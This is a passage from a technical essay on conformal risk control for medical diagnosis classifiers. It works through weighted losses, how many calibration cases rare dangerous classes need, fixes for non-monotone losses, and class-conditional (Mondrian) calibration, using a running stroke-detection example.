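Adding up losses assumes that preventing enough small harms can make up for a large one. In the running example, preventing 100 ordinary misses makes up for one additional dangerous miss. If a dangerous miss means death or permanent disability, many people would reject that ratio, and some would reject any ratio. A defender of CRC can assign a larger loss to dangerous misses, but CRC needs a finite loss bound B, so preventing some finite number of ordinary misses will still make up for a dangerous one.

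CRC also assigns a loss to each case separately, so the loss can't reflect harm that grows faster than the number of missed cases. If the dangerous class is an infectious disease, missing 50 cases in one month might let an outbreak spread, which is far worse than 50 times the harm of one missed case.

A cautious user cannot fully make up for the average target, because caution based on a prediction set covers only the labels in it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a risk-neutral decision-maker minimises expected loss, whereas a prediction set gives no probabilities for its labels and so suits worst-case reasoning. A doctor can choose the treatment that does best under the worst diagnosis in the set, but this takes no precaution against a stroke that the set omits. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* shows that prediction sets contain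 all the information needed by an agent who wants to guarantee the best possible outcome with a stated probability. If that probability is 95%, however, the agent ignores the worst 5% of outcomes, and every case of a class with a prevalence of 0.5% could fall within that 5% and make up only a tenth of it.

#### Who bears the misses

An average loss doesn't show how the losses are distributed across people. Barber and colleagues describe a system that is right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25, because better predictions for older patients make up the difference. They argue that a patient gets no comfort from learning that someone else's precise prediction balances out their own wrong one. In the running example, the harm from small sets would fall on the 50 people with the dangerous condition, while the other 9,950 would get most of the benefit, which is fewer unnecessary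 tests.

The defender can reply that nobody knows in advance who the 50 are, which is a good reply when the risk is spread evenly. If every patient has the same 0.5% chance of being one of them, the average loss is also each patient's own expected loss, and each could reasonably prefer the system with the lowest average. The reply fails when the dangerous condition is concentrated in a recognisable group, such as people with a certain inherited mutation, because members of that group know beforehand that they will bear more than their share of the misses.

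#### A limit instead of a minimum

CRC doesn't minimise expected cost, so even someone who accepts expected cost as the target has a reason to be dissatisfied with CRC. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound that keeps the expected loss close to α when there is enough calibration data. If a developer trains a more accurate classifier and recalibrates at the same α, the expected loss returns to roughly where it was, unless the smallest sets already meet the limit. The sets get smaller, but patients with strokes may not benefit.

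To minimise the expected penalty, the developer would also have to set a penalty for extra labels. If the penalty is 1 for an extra label, because of the further tests it leads to, and 100 for a missed stroke, the system should include stroke whenever its probability is above 1%. For a scan with a 2% chance of stroke, the penalty is 1 for including the label and 2 on average for omitting it. A system calibrated with CRC may still omit it, because the average loss is already below α without it. Bates and colleagues mention methods that maximise a utility balancing set size against coverage, but they aim for a guaranteed limit instead.

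The expected-cost argument therefore supports a different procedure from CRC. It would justify CRC's threshold only if α happened to match the point where further labels cost more than the misses they prevent, and the calibration rule does not ensure that it does. CRC's limit is still useful to someone with a good reason for choosing a particular α.

### Choosing weights in practice: ordinal grades

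In *Conformal Risk Control for Ordinal Classification*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2024) apply cost-weighted CRC to labels that have a natural order, such as the severity of a disease. They assume that misdiagnosing a severe condition does more harm than misdiagnosing a mild one. They set each class's weight to the loss for missing it and scale the weights so that the largest is 1.

Their prediction sets are unbroken ranges, such as grades 2 to 4. To build one, the algorithm multiplies the classifier's probability for each grade by the grade's weight and starts from the grade with the largest product. It then repeatedly adds whichever neighbouring grade has the larger product, until the sum of the products reaches a level that depends on λ. The weights thus affect both which grades enter first and how far the range extends. Requiring an unbroken range is a drawback for severe cases that look healthy,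 because an algorithm that starts from grade 0 can include grade 4 only by including every grade in between.

Xu and colleagues set the weights by simple rules. In simulated data with ten classes, they gave class i a weight of i in one test and doubled the weights of the upper five classes in another. With photographs of faces sorted into five-year age groups, they doubled the weights of the four youngest or the four oldest groups. With retinal images graded from 0 (no diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina) to 4 (the most advanced form), they doubled the weights of grades 3 and 4. None of these weights came from an estimate of harm to patients. Making that estimate is the hardest part of setting the weights, though a paper introducing a method can reasonably leave it out.

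The risk was very close to α in most tests, and weighting generally moved the sets in the intended direction. When Xu and colleagues fixed the average set size at three age groups, doubling the weights of the youngest groups shifted the sets towards lower ages, and doubling those of the oldest had the opposite effect. For the retinal images, with an average of two grades per set, the shift towards severe grades was slight. In the simulated data, weighting also produced larger sets at the same α.

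The values of α for the retinal images ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. When the largest weight is 1, the limit constrains a class with that weight only if the class's prevalence is above α, so a severe grade would have to make up more than 2% of all cases at the strictest level and more than 20% at the loosest. At α = 0.20 the limit no longer had any effect. The measured risk was about 0.15 with or without the extra weight, probably because the sets had already shrunk to single grades and could not get smaller. The classes in the simulation were all the same size, so it could not show what happens to a rare one.

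Xu and colleagues report the overall risk and leave two questions for later work: how the weights affect the coverage of each class, and how to choose the weights and α for a given problem. The bound on m gives part of an answer. To guarantee a class miss rate of at most m*, the loss for that class must be at least

L = α/(π × m*).

With α = 0.05 and a dangerous-class prevalence of 0.005, limiting misses of that class to 10% requires assigning each one a loss of 100, compared with 1 for an ordinary miss. Limiting them to 2% requires a loss of 500. Doubling the loss from 1 to 2 would leave the bound on the miss rate at 5, and the bound has no effect until it falls below 1. A developer who chooses the loss to reach a given miss rate is setting a coverage target for one class rather than estimating harm. The loss needed to meet that target also depends on the class's prevalence, so the guarantee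 weakens if the class becomes rarer after calibration.

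## Why strict risk bounds enlarge prediction sets, and what ambiguity costs

### How much calibration data a high loss requires

A loss of 100 for each dangerous miss makes α = 0.05 a real limit on the dangerous class, but it also sets the loss bound B at 100. The CRC rule adds B to the total calibration loss before comparing the sum with α(n+1). Even a classifier that makes no mistakes can pass only if B/(n+1) is at most α, so the smallest usable calibration set has

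n = B/α − 1

cases. In the running example this is 100/0.05 − 1 = 1,999. With one case fewer, no threshold qualifies, the system falls back on λ_max, and every prediction set contains every label.

The next table assumes that dangerous cases make up their usual 0.5% of the calibration set. The last column shows how many dangerous cases the system can miss under the rule if it misses no ordinary ones.

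| n | Dangerous cases | α(n+1) | Calibration loss allowed | Dangerous misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 5 | 50 | No threshold qualifies | – |
| 1,999 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,999 | 20 | 200 | 100 | 1 (5%) |
| 9,999 | 50 | 500 | 400 | 4 (8%) |
| 19,999 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 9 (9%) |
| 99,999 | 500 | 5,000 | 4,900 | 49 (9.8%) |

With 1,999 cases, the threshold λ has to be high enough for every set to contain the true label. If a case's score is the lowest λ at which its true label enters the set, λ must equal the highest of the 1,999 scores. Ignoring ties, a new case has a 1 in 2,000 chance of scoring higher, so a user who asked for an average loss of at most 0.05 gets 99.95% marginal coverage. That much coverage is necessary only if the highest-scoring case is always a dangerous one. If it is always an ordinary one, the expected loss is 0.0005, a hundredth of the limit, and the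 sets are much larger than they need to be.

A single labelling error can have the same effect. Suppose an annotator records a clearly normal scan as a cyst. The classifier gives cyst almost no probability, so λ has to rise until the sets include labels this improbable. With 9,999 cases, the same error uses up only 1 of the 400 units of allowed loss.

Loosening α doesn't help a developer who has a class miss rate m* in mind. The loss needed for that miss rate is α/(π × m*), and putting it in place of B gives a minimum of

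n = 1/(π × m*) − 1,

in which α no longer appears. Limiting misses to 10% of a class with a prevalence of 0.5% takes 1,999 cases, and limiting them to 2% takes 9,999. If the class is ten times rarer, the 10% limit takes 19,999. A developer who uses the uncertain estimate of harm from the previous section, with an average of 1,090 per miss, needs 21,799 cases at α = 0.05.

The high-probability guarantee of Bates and colleagues needs even more data. As a rule of thumb, they consider a calibration set large enough when the upper confidence bound is within 10% of the true risk. In their simulations with losses between 0 and 1, this took about 1,000 cases at α = 0.1, a few thousand at 0.01 and about 10,000 at 0.001. With losses scaled to the same range, the running example's α is 0.0005, which is stricter than any level they simulated.

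The choice of confidence bound greatly affects how many cases are needed at such levels. With δ = 0.1, the simple Hoeffding margin falls to 0.0005 only at about 4.6 million cases. For 0/1 losses, Bates and colleagues recommend an exact bound based on the binomial distribution. If the developer treats every miss as dangerous, this bound certifies the limit after about 4,600 cases without a miss. That is a little more than twice the minimum for CRC, which seems a modest increase for 90% confidence in the threshold.

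More data cannot entirely remove the need for large sets. However large n is, the system must still include the dangerous label for at least 45 of the 50 dangerous cases, and the classifier may score many of those like ordinary cases. The number of extra labels this takes depends on the order in which labels enter the sets.

### Two ways of building the sets

Suppose the classifier assigns these (invented) probabilities to a scan, and suppose they are correct.

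| Label | Probability | Loss for a miss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.900 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Old scar | 0.040 | 1 | 0.040 |
| Each of six other conditions | 0.009 | 1 | 0.009 |
| Stroke | 0.004 | 100 | 0.400 |
| Cyst | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |

A set's expected loss is the sum of the products in the last column for the labels it omits. A system can add the most likely label first, or the label with the largest product first, as Bates and colleagues do in the method described earlier.

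| Labels in the set | Expected loss, likeliest first | Expected loss, largest product first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| 2 | 0.456 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.447 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

When labels are added in order of probability, stroke is the ninth to enter, and the expected loss stays above 0.4 until it does. The seven labels between normal and stroke together reduce the loss by less than 0.1. When labels are added in order of the products instead, stroke enters second, and four labels are enough to bring the loss below 0.05.

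CRC limits the average loss over all scans, so the loss on an individual scan can exceed 0.05. But all scans share one threshold. If a strict limit on a rare class such as stroke requires a threshold low enough to include it at a probability of 0.004, every set will also include every other label with a probability of at least 0.004, however harmless the condition.

Ranking by the products avoids this, but it puts stroke into nearly every set. The four-label set above uses a cut-off of 0.009, so an ordinary label needs a probability of 0.009, but stroke needs only 0.00009, or about one in 11,000. A calibrated classifier gives stroke an average probability of 0.005, more than 50 times what stroke needs to be included. A set omits stroke only when the classifier is almost certain there isn't one. If 9,500 of the 10,000 sets list stroke and all 50 strokes are among them, a doctor will find one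 stroke for every 190 sets that mention it.

Bates and colleagues proved that this ordering gives the smallest average set, but another ordering may still be better for patients. Set size counts an extra "old scar", which a doctor can disregard, the same as an extra "stroke", which may call for urgent tests. The proof also assumes exact probabilities. Multiplying the probability of stroke by 100 also multiplies the classifier's error by 100, and stroke is the class with the fewest training examples. If the classifier gives stroke a probability of 0.00005 when the correct value is 0.0005, the product is 0.005 instead of 0.05, and stroke drops out of the set at a cut-off of 0.009. Calibration preserves the guarantee by lowering the cut-off for every scan, which makes all the sets larger.

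The theory also covers a more general loss, in which omitting one label can do harm even when another is correct. Let ℓ(y, z) be the harm from omitting label z when the true label is y. The best sets then include z whenever the average of ℓ(y, z) over the possible true labels y is above a cut-off. A hospital could use this loss if a doctor needs to see two related diagnoses side by side to choose a treatment. The loss still has no term for harm caused by including extra labels.

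### What the guarantee leaves out

A prediction set with more than one label can lead to human review, further tests, delay or a false alarm, and CRC does not limit these consequences. A system that returns all ten labels for every scan has zero loss and satisfies the guarantee at every α, although its output is the same for every patient. CRC chooses the smallest threshold that passes its rule, which avoids needlessly large sets, but the theorem does not limit how large the sets may have to be.

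Even if reviewing one ambiguous prediction set adds little loss, reviewing many can add more than the total loss that the risk bound allows. At α = 0.05, the bounded loss over 10,000 cases totals at most 500 on average. If an ordinary miss counts as a loss of 1 and each review as 0.1, reviewing all 10,000 cases adds 1,000.

How much review is worthwhile depends largely on how often the model is wrong. Yang and colleagues (2024) applied conformal prediction to an AI model for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening illness caused by infection. On an outside database, the system flagged 4,004 predictions (38.6%) for clinicians to review. It made 1,221 errors (11.8%), compared with 4,540 (43.8%) for the AI's single predictions. If the clinicians got the flagged cases right, 4,004 reviews avoided 3,319 errors, or about 1.2 reviews for each error avoided.

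Few hospitals would object to that ratio. It was possible because the model's single predictions were wrong in more than 40% of cases, so a flagged case was quite likely to need a second look. In the running example, stroke appears in 9,500 prediction sets, so doctors would have to review 190 cases for each stroke, even if the classifier alone would have missed all 50 strokes. When the dangerous class is rarer, doctors see more false alarms for each real one and find it harder to give each alarm proper attention.

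### Why a penalty for large sets breaks the guarantee

A natural response is to add a penalty for ambiguity to the loss and use CRC to control the total. Suppose each label beyond the first adds 0.01. If labels are added in descending order of their products, the expected total loss for the scan above is 0.496 with one label, 0.106 with two and 0.076 with three. It then starts to rise, because including each of the six other conditions reduces the expected original loss by 0.009 but adds a penalty of 0.01. With all ten labels, the total is 0.09.

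The penalty violates two conditions of the CRC theorem. The loss is no longer monotone, since it rises with each label added after the true one. The most inclusive setting also no longer meets the limit of 0.05, because its loss is 0.09 for every case. For this scan, no set in the sequence has an expected total loss as low as 0.05, so the classifier may be unable to give a user both few misses and little ambiguity.

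Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. Aldirawi, Li and Guo worked through the counterexample in detail in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*. The largest loss is 1, and the developer chooses λ from a list of candidate settings. At each of the first m settings, every case has a loss of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of its losses at the other settings. Because p is greater than α, all m settings are unsafe. The last setting always has zero loss.

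CRC takes the first setting whose calibration losses are low enough. Let q be the chance that one unsafe setting passes by luck. The chance that at least one of the m passes is 1 − (1 − q)^m, and any that passes has a true risk of p. The expected loss on a new case is therefore

p × (1 − (1 − q)^m).

For example, with 19 calibration cases and α = 0.2, a setting passes if it has at most three losses. When p = 0.4, this happens about 2.3% of the time.

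| Unsafe settings (m) | Chance that at least one passes | Expected loss on a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.40 |

The limit of 0.2 still holds with ten unsafe settings, but with a hundred the expected loss far exceeds it, because the rule is much more likely to pick one that looks safe by chance. Raising p towards 1 makes such settings rarer, but a long enough list will still contain one, and the expected loss then approaches its maximum.

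Monotonicity prevents this because a calibration case's loss never increases as the threshold rises. Trying a thousand thresholds therefore doesn't give a thousand independent chances of finding a low loss by luck.

The counterexample exaggerates the danger in most applications, because a penalty on set size doesn't behave like a series of coin flips. But it proves that the CRC guarantee doesn't automatically extend to non-monotone losses. One general remedy, from Angelopoulos and colleagues, is to replace the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that λ or any larger one. The new loss is monotone and never below the original, so CRC controls both. But in the example above, the loss with all ten labels is 0.09, so the replacement loss is at least 0.09 at every threshold, and no threshold can meet a limit of 0.05. The remedy is therefore useful only for losses that are already nearly monotone.

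### Two repairs for non-monotone losses

#### Algorithmic stability

The first of two repairs published in 2026 starts from how much a single case can influence the choice of threshold. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos considers leaving out each of the n+1 cases (the n calibration cases and the new one) in turn, choosing the threshold using the rest, and recording the loss on the omitted case. The average of these n+1 losses has the same expected value as the loss on the new case, because under exchangeability any of the cases could have been the new one.

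A reference algorithm chooses its threshold using all n+1 cases. The original algorithm is β-stable if its expected leave-one-out loss exceeds the reference algorithm's expected loss by at most β. This implies the theorem that if the reference algorithm's expected loss is at most α − β, the original algorithm's is at most α. Ordinary CRC with a monotone loss has β = 0, so the theorem reduces to the original guarantee.

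β depends on the loss. For any bounded loss with a perfectly safe final setting, the same work proves that choosing from a fixed grid of thresholds adds an excess that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The excess shrinks as 1/(n+1) if the loss changes smoothly with the threshold and the average loss crosses α once, steeply, without coming close to it again. If there were two separate crossings, removing one case could shift the chosen threshold from one crossing to the other.

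The theory also covers selective classification, in which a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. The aim is to limit the error rate among the answers. Removing one case can move the threshold up or down the ranking of confidences. If K is the largest such move, in ranks, the excess error is at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n+1).

Angelopoulos estimates β by bootstrapping, which means resampling the calibration set with replacement many times and measuring the instability in each resampled dataset. In selective classification on ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with uncorrected CRC and slightly above it when the estimate was subtracted from α. In a task that limited the share of non-polyp pixels in polyp outlines, using 500 images, the estimate was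 0.00007 and the correction made no visible difference. Angelopoulos leaves a proof that the bootstrap estimate is reliable to future work, so the guarantee in practice depends on how accurate the estimate is.

These results are encouraging for losses in which every case has a similar weight. With 1,000 ImageNet cases, removing one changes the average loss by about 0.001, which is 1% of the limit when α is 0.1. In the running example with 1,999 cases, removing one dangerous case can change the average by 0.05, which is the entire limit. A threshold that depends so heavily on single cases is unlikely to be stable. The bootstrap also resamples only cases in the calibration set, so it cannot show the effect of a kind of dangerous case that the set lacks.

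#### A finite grid of thresholds

Aldirawi, Li and Guo leave the loss as it is and calculate how much the search over m candidate thresholds can add to the risk. For independent cases with losses between 0 and B, and a final setting whose risk is at most α, they prove that the expected loss under the CRC rule is at most α + D, where

D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

The first term dominates, and it grows only slowly with the number of thresholds. Going from 100 to 200 thresholds raises D by about 5%. To keep the expected loss at or below α itself, a developer can run the rule at α − D, provided that α − D is positive and at least as large as the final setting's risk.

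The formula needs no estimate of stability, but it is proportional to B.

| n | D with 100 thresholds, B = 1 | D with 100 thresholds, B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0563 | 5.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.0178 | 1.78 |
| 100,000 | 0.0056 | 0.56 |

At 10,000 cases, the excess is less than a tenth of the limit for a loss between 0 and 1 and α = 0.2, but more than 35 times the limit for B = 100 and α = 0.05. In the second setting, D falls to 0.05 only at about 12.7 million calibration cases, about 63,000 of them dangerous, whereas ordinary CRC becomes usable at 1,999 cases.

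That figure probably overstates what is necessary. The formula depends on the range of the loss but not its variance, which can be small when large losses are rare. Aldirawi and colleagues derive tighter corrections for such cases. They also prove that for some losses the excess is of the order √(log m/n), so no general proof for the CRC rule can improve on that rate. However, the constant in this lower bound depends on α, and the result doesn't show that a rare, high-loss class requires millions of cases.

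The experiment tested the method on object detection in COCO photographs. The loss gave 65% of the weight to the share of objects missed and 35% to a penalty on set size. The penalty started at the fourth detection and reached its maximum at the eighth. The experiment compared the methods over 3,000 random splits, with 2,500 calibration images and α = 0.33.

| Method | Splits with measured risk above α | Average set size |
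|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRC | About 48% | 5.1 |
| CRC with the loss made monotone | About 2% | 12.6 |
| CRC at the lowered level α − D | About 1% | 8.7 |

Ordinary CRC kept the average risk close to α, which is better than the worst case would suggest, but it left almost no margin for an unlucky split. The grid correction left a margin, with much smaller sets than the monotone version. However, the conditions for its exact guarantee do not appear to hold here. The formula gives a lowered level of about 0.29, but the measured risk of the final setting was about 0.32. The experiment is therefore evidence that the correction works in practice, but it is not an example of the theorem.

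In the simulation with artificial data, the corrected method stayed below α = 0.15 in all 400 repetitions and produced the smallest sets of any method. But its final setting returns an empty set, which is a safe choice because the loss counts wrong labels and set size but not missing labels. A developer who adds an ambiguity penalty for a medical system has to check that the sets don't omit the dangerous label, because a heavy enough penalty makes omitting it optimal.

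### Limiting one cost and reducing the other

*Conformal Non-Coverage Risk Control* (CNCRC), a paper on the website of the ICML machine-learning conference, distinguishes non-coverage risk, which comes from leaving out the true label, from ambiguity risk. According to its abstract, CNCRC uses risk-weighted nonconformity scores to guarantee an upper bound on catastrophic non-coverage risk and reduce ambiguity risk as far as possible. Users can choose between a version for maximum robustness and one for maximum efficiency.

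It makes sense to treat non-coverage and ambiguity unequally because limits on both may be impossible to meet together, as the ten-label scan showed, while returning every label always meets a limit on non-coverage. The developer also doesn't have to decide how many extra labels are as bad as one missed stroke, which any combined loss requires.

The abstract reports that CNCRC met strict limits in adversarial settings and outperformed every baseline on a large clinical benchmark. It omits the score formula, the theorem and the numerical clinical results, so readers cannot judge how large the improvement was or whether it extended to the rarest diagnoses. If CNCRC bounds risk averaged over all cases, it can leave a rare class unprotected, as CRC can.

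### Ambiguity as a loss of options

The number of labels in a prediction set is a poor measure of the harm from ambiguity, because what matters to a patient is what the doctor does. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues therefore assign a utility to each combination of an action and a true label. Each case gets a utility certificate, a number that the actual utility equals or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. The decision-maker wants the highest average certificate.

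They prove that the best policy is to apply the worst-case rule from the previous section to a suitable prediction set with coverage of at least 1 − α. For example, suppose a doctor has two options, with these invented utilities:

| Action | Normal | Old scar | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Order a further scan | 99 | 99 | 99 |

If the set is {normal}, the doctor sends the patient home, and the certificate is 100. If "old scar" is added, going home is still the best choice and still guarantees 100. Adding "stroke" changes the action to a further scan and lowers the certificate to 99. If all the other ordinary conditions have the same utilities as an old scar, the nine-label set from the earlier example has the same certificate as {normal, stroke}. Ranking labels by cost × probability therefore shortens the list for this doctor but doesn't make the decision easier.

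The best sets for such a decision-maker don't generally come from thresholding a score, and they aren't always nested. A stricter limit can only add labels under CRC, but here it may lead the decision-maker to a different action, and the set then changes to the labels that action handles well. Methods that adjust a single λ can therefore miss the best policy. Kiyani and colleagues built an algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, around these sets and tested it on medical diagnosis and recommendation tasks. They report that it achieved higher utility at each risk level than several conformal methods and than acting on the model's single best prediction.

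They also explain why a developer can't simply use the certificate as a loss in CRC. The worst-case utility rises as labels leave the set, so a trivial set can make any such risk look acceptable. Miss losses have the opposite problem, because the full set satisfies any bound on them. Their method therefore needs a coverage requirement alongside the utility objective.

Kiyani and colleagues note that a calibrated forecast, whose probabilities match the observed frequencies, is the right tool for a risk-neutral decision-maker. In the example, a risk-neutral doctor sends home the patient with a 0.4% probability of stroke, because a further scan is worthwhile only above 1%. A doctor who acts on the worst label in each set scans every patient whose set contains stroke. If all 10,000 patients' sets contain it, scanning them loses 10,000 units, twice the 5,000 lost by sending everyone home and missing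 all 50 strokes.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Robustness Control*, argue that covering the true outcome is sufficient for a robust decision but often too conservative. For instance, if a patient has had a stroke, a prediction set that contains a tumour but omits stroke fails to cover the true outcome. The omission does the patient no harm if the set still leads the doctor to order a scan that would reveal either condition.

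A guarantee that holds on average over all patients can still fail for those who receive a particular treatment. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) extends the approach so that the guarantee holds separately for each action, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know before sending someone home. The guarantee still needs a strict limit when the danger is rare, because a 5% failure rate among 9,000 patients sent home allows 450 failures, which could include all 50 strokes.

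#### Hedging against labels outside the set

The rule based on the worst label in the set gives no weight to labels outside it. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution of labels that the coverage guarantee permits. In the simplest case, where the only information is that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, an action's worst expected loss is

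worst loss inside the set + α × (any additional loss possible outside it).

Suppose a patient's prediction set is {normal} and α = 0.05. Sending the patient home has a loss of 0 if the scan is normal and 100 if there is a stroke, so the worst expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. A further scan has a loss of 1, so the doctor should order it even though the set excludes stroke. The same holds for every patient unless coverage is at least 99%. Below that level, the sets don't affect the decision, because marginal coverage alone allows every miss to be a stroke.

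A 10% limit on the class miss rate removes that possibility. On average, the sets then omit stroke for at most five of the 50 stroke patients, so sending home every patient whose set omits stroke costs at most 500 units. Scanning those patients instead costs one unit each, so sending them home is certain to be the better policy only if more than 500 of the 10,000 sets omit stroke. The limit is therefore useful to the doctor only when the classifier can rule out stroke for enough people.

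## Guarantees for each class and the data they need

A developer can limit the class miss rate directly by calibrating only on cases from that class. The limit then does not depend on the class's prevalence or on an estimate of harm. However, this method requires enough calibration cases from the class, and a rare class has few.

### Mondrian calibration

Mondrian calibration splits the calibration set by true label and applies split conformal prediction separately to each part. For a class with n_y calibration cases and a target miss rate of m*, the threshold is the ⌈(n_y+1)(1−m*)⌉-th smallest score in that class. The prediction set for a new case includes every label for which the case's score is at most that label's threshold.

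Suppose a calibration set contains ten strokes, and the user will accept a miss for at most 20% of strokes. The scores are again one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, here stroke:

0.35, 0.48, 0.60, 0.71, 0.79, 0.86, 0.91, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99.

The rank is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9, so the stroke threshold is 0.97, and a set includes stroke whenever the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.03. The classifier does much better on the other classes. If their scores give thresholds of 0.30 for normal and 0.90 for old scar, those classes need probabilities of at least 0.70 and 0.10. A scan with 0.91 on normal, 0.05 on old scar and 0.04 on stroke then gets the set {normal, stroke}. A shared threshold that included stroke at 0.03 would also have included old scar.

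The usual rank argument now applies to strokes alone, so the set for a new stroke has a 9/11 chance of including the stroke label. The thresholds for other labels don't affect whether stroke enters the set. A developer can therefore choose a different target for each class, such as 1% for stroke and 20% for old scar.

### A general loss within one class

The same approach works for partial errors. A hospital may want to limit the average share of pixels that a system misses when it outlines malignant tumours. The CRC theorem requires exchangeable losses, and the losses within one class satisfy this as well as those of the whole population. The developer can therefore apply the CRC rule to the n_y cases of class y and take the smallest λ for which

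n_y/(n_y+1) × R̂_y(λ) + B_y/(n_y+1) ≤ α_y.

Here R̂_y is the average loss on the class's calibration cases, B_y is the largest loss a case of that class can incur, and α_y is the limit for the class. The expected loss on a new case from class y is then at most α_y.

When one λ determines the whole output, the system can't choose it by class, because nobody knows whether a new tumour is malignant when the system outlines it. The developer can instead compute a λ for each class and use the largest for every tumour. Every class still meets its limit, because the loss never rises with λ, but benign tumours are outlined as generously as malignant ones.

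If every miss in a class has the same loss, scaling that loss and the limit together leaves the allowed miss rate unchanged. With a loss of 100 per missed stroke, a limit of 10 per stroke means a miss rate of at most 10%, and so does a limit of 1 with a loss of 10. If the losses differ, a limit on the class average can still allow the most harmful cases to be missed. Suppose a tenth of strokes are severe and have a loss of 100, while the rest have a loss of 20. Missing every severe stroke and no others gives an average loss of 10 per stroke, which a limit of 10 allows. To prevent this, the developer would have to treat severe stroke as a separate class with its own calibration cases.

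### The minimum number of cases

The Mondrian rule gives a finite threshold only if the rank it calls for is no larger than the number of scores:

(n_y+1)(1−m*) ≤ n_y, or equivalently n_y ≥ 1/m* − 1.

| Target miss rate m* | Minimum cases from the class | Records containing that many on average, at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 99 | 19,800 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 199,800 |

Below this minimum, the threshold is infinite, so every prediction set includes the label (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*). The guarantee still holds, but a doctor learns nothing from a stroke label that appears on all 10,000 scans.

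The record counts are averages. A random sample of 1,800 records has about a 46% chance of containing fewer than nine dangerous cases, and a developer who wants to be 95% sure of getting at least nine needs about 2,900 records. Because the guarantee concerns strokes alone, a hospital can instead take confirmed strokes from its archive without labelling thousands of normal scans. The archived strokes must be exchangeable with future ones, which they won't be if the archive holds mainly severe cases.

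### Three routes to the same limit

Two other methods can limit the class miss rate without splitting the data by class. Neither needs noticeably fewer dangerous cases.

One way to limit the miss rate for the dangerous class is to weight the loss. By the earlier calculation, assigning a loss of L = α/(π × m*) to each dangerous miss keeps the class miss rate at or below m*.

A developer can also limit the miss rate for a class by controlling several risks at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when each risk has its own limit, the developer can run the CRC rule separately for each one and use the largest resulting threshold. For example, a hospital could limit the overall miss rate to 0.05 and add a second loss that equals 1 for a missed dangerous case and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this second loss is π × m, where π is the proportion of cases that are dangerous and m is the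 miss rate among them, so limiting it to π × m* keeps m at or below m*.

To compare the methods, let n_d be the number of dangerous cases in the calibration set, k the number of them missed at a given threshold, and u the number of ordinary cases missed. After some rearranging, the threshold passes if

- Mondrian calibration: k + 1 ≤ m* × (n_d + 1)
- separate risk for the dangerous class: k + 1 ≤ m* × π(n + 1)
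- weighted loss: k + 1 + u/L ≤ m* × π(n + 1).

If the calibration set has the usual share of dangerous cases, n_d is πn, and the right-hand sides differ by only m*(1 − π), or about a tenth of a case when m* is 10%. The left-hand sides are at least 1 even when k and u are zero, so every method needs roughly 1/m* dangerous cases before any threshold can pass.

The next table shows how many dangerous calibration cases the system may miss under each rule in the running example, with m* = 10%, α = 0.05 and L = 100.

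| n | Dangerous cases | Mondrian calibration | Separate risk | Weighted loss, if no ordinary misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 9 | 0 | No threshold passes | No threshold passes |
| 1,999 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9,999 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 19,999 | 100 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The requirement comes from the data, not the methods. A new dangerous case has a 1/(n_d+1) chance of scoring higher than every dangerous case in the calibration set, and reweighting doesn't change that.

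With a weighted loss, ordinary misses count toward the same limit as dangerous ones, so at n = 9,999, a threshold that misses 100 ordinary cases may miss only three dangerous ones. With a separate risk, ordinary misses don't count toward the dangerous class's limit, but all labels still share one threshold, so the hardest class to cover determines the size of every set.

Both of these methods also take the prevalence as given. If a calibration set of 9,999 contains 40 dangerous cases instead of 50, the separate-risk rule still allows four misses, which is now 10% of the dangerous cases, while Mondrian calibration allows three. Mondrian calibration also keeps its guarantee if the class later becomes rarer, as long as the cases within the class don't change. It is usually the better choice for a single dangerous class named in advance.

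### How uncertain a small class remains

Nine cases are enough for the guarantee but not for much confidence in the resulting threshold. With nine strokes and a 10% target, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. Long-run coverage falls below a level c only if all nine scores lie in the lowest share c of stroke scores, which has probability c⁹ when scores are continuous. Coverage therefore follows a Beta(9,1) distribution, whose mean is exactly 90%. But 0.8⁹ is 0.134, so about 13% of calibration sets would give stroke less than 80% coverage.

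| Strokes in the calibration set | Distribution of coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Beta(9,1) | 39% | 13% |
| 50 | Beta(46,5) | 43% | 2% |
| 99 | Beta(90,10) | 46% | 0.3% |

More data brings coverage closer to 90%, but coverage can still be slightly above or below that level, so more data makes a large shortfall unlikely without reducing the chance of a small one.

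A user who wants 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10% can collect n strokes, where 0.9^n is at most 0.1, and set the threshold at the highest score among them. This takes 22 strokes, or about 4,400 records. Lowering the limit to 1% at the same confidence takes 230 strokes, or about 46,000 records.

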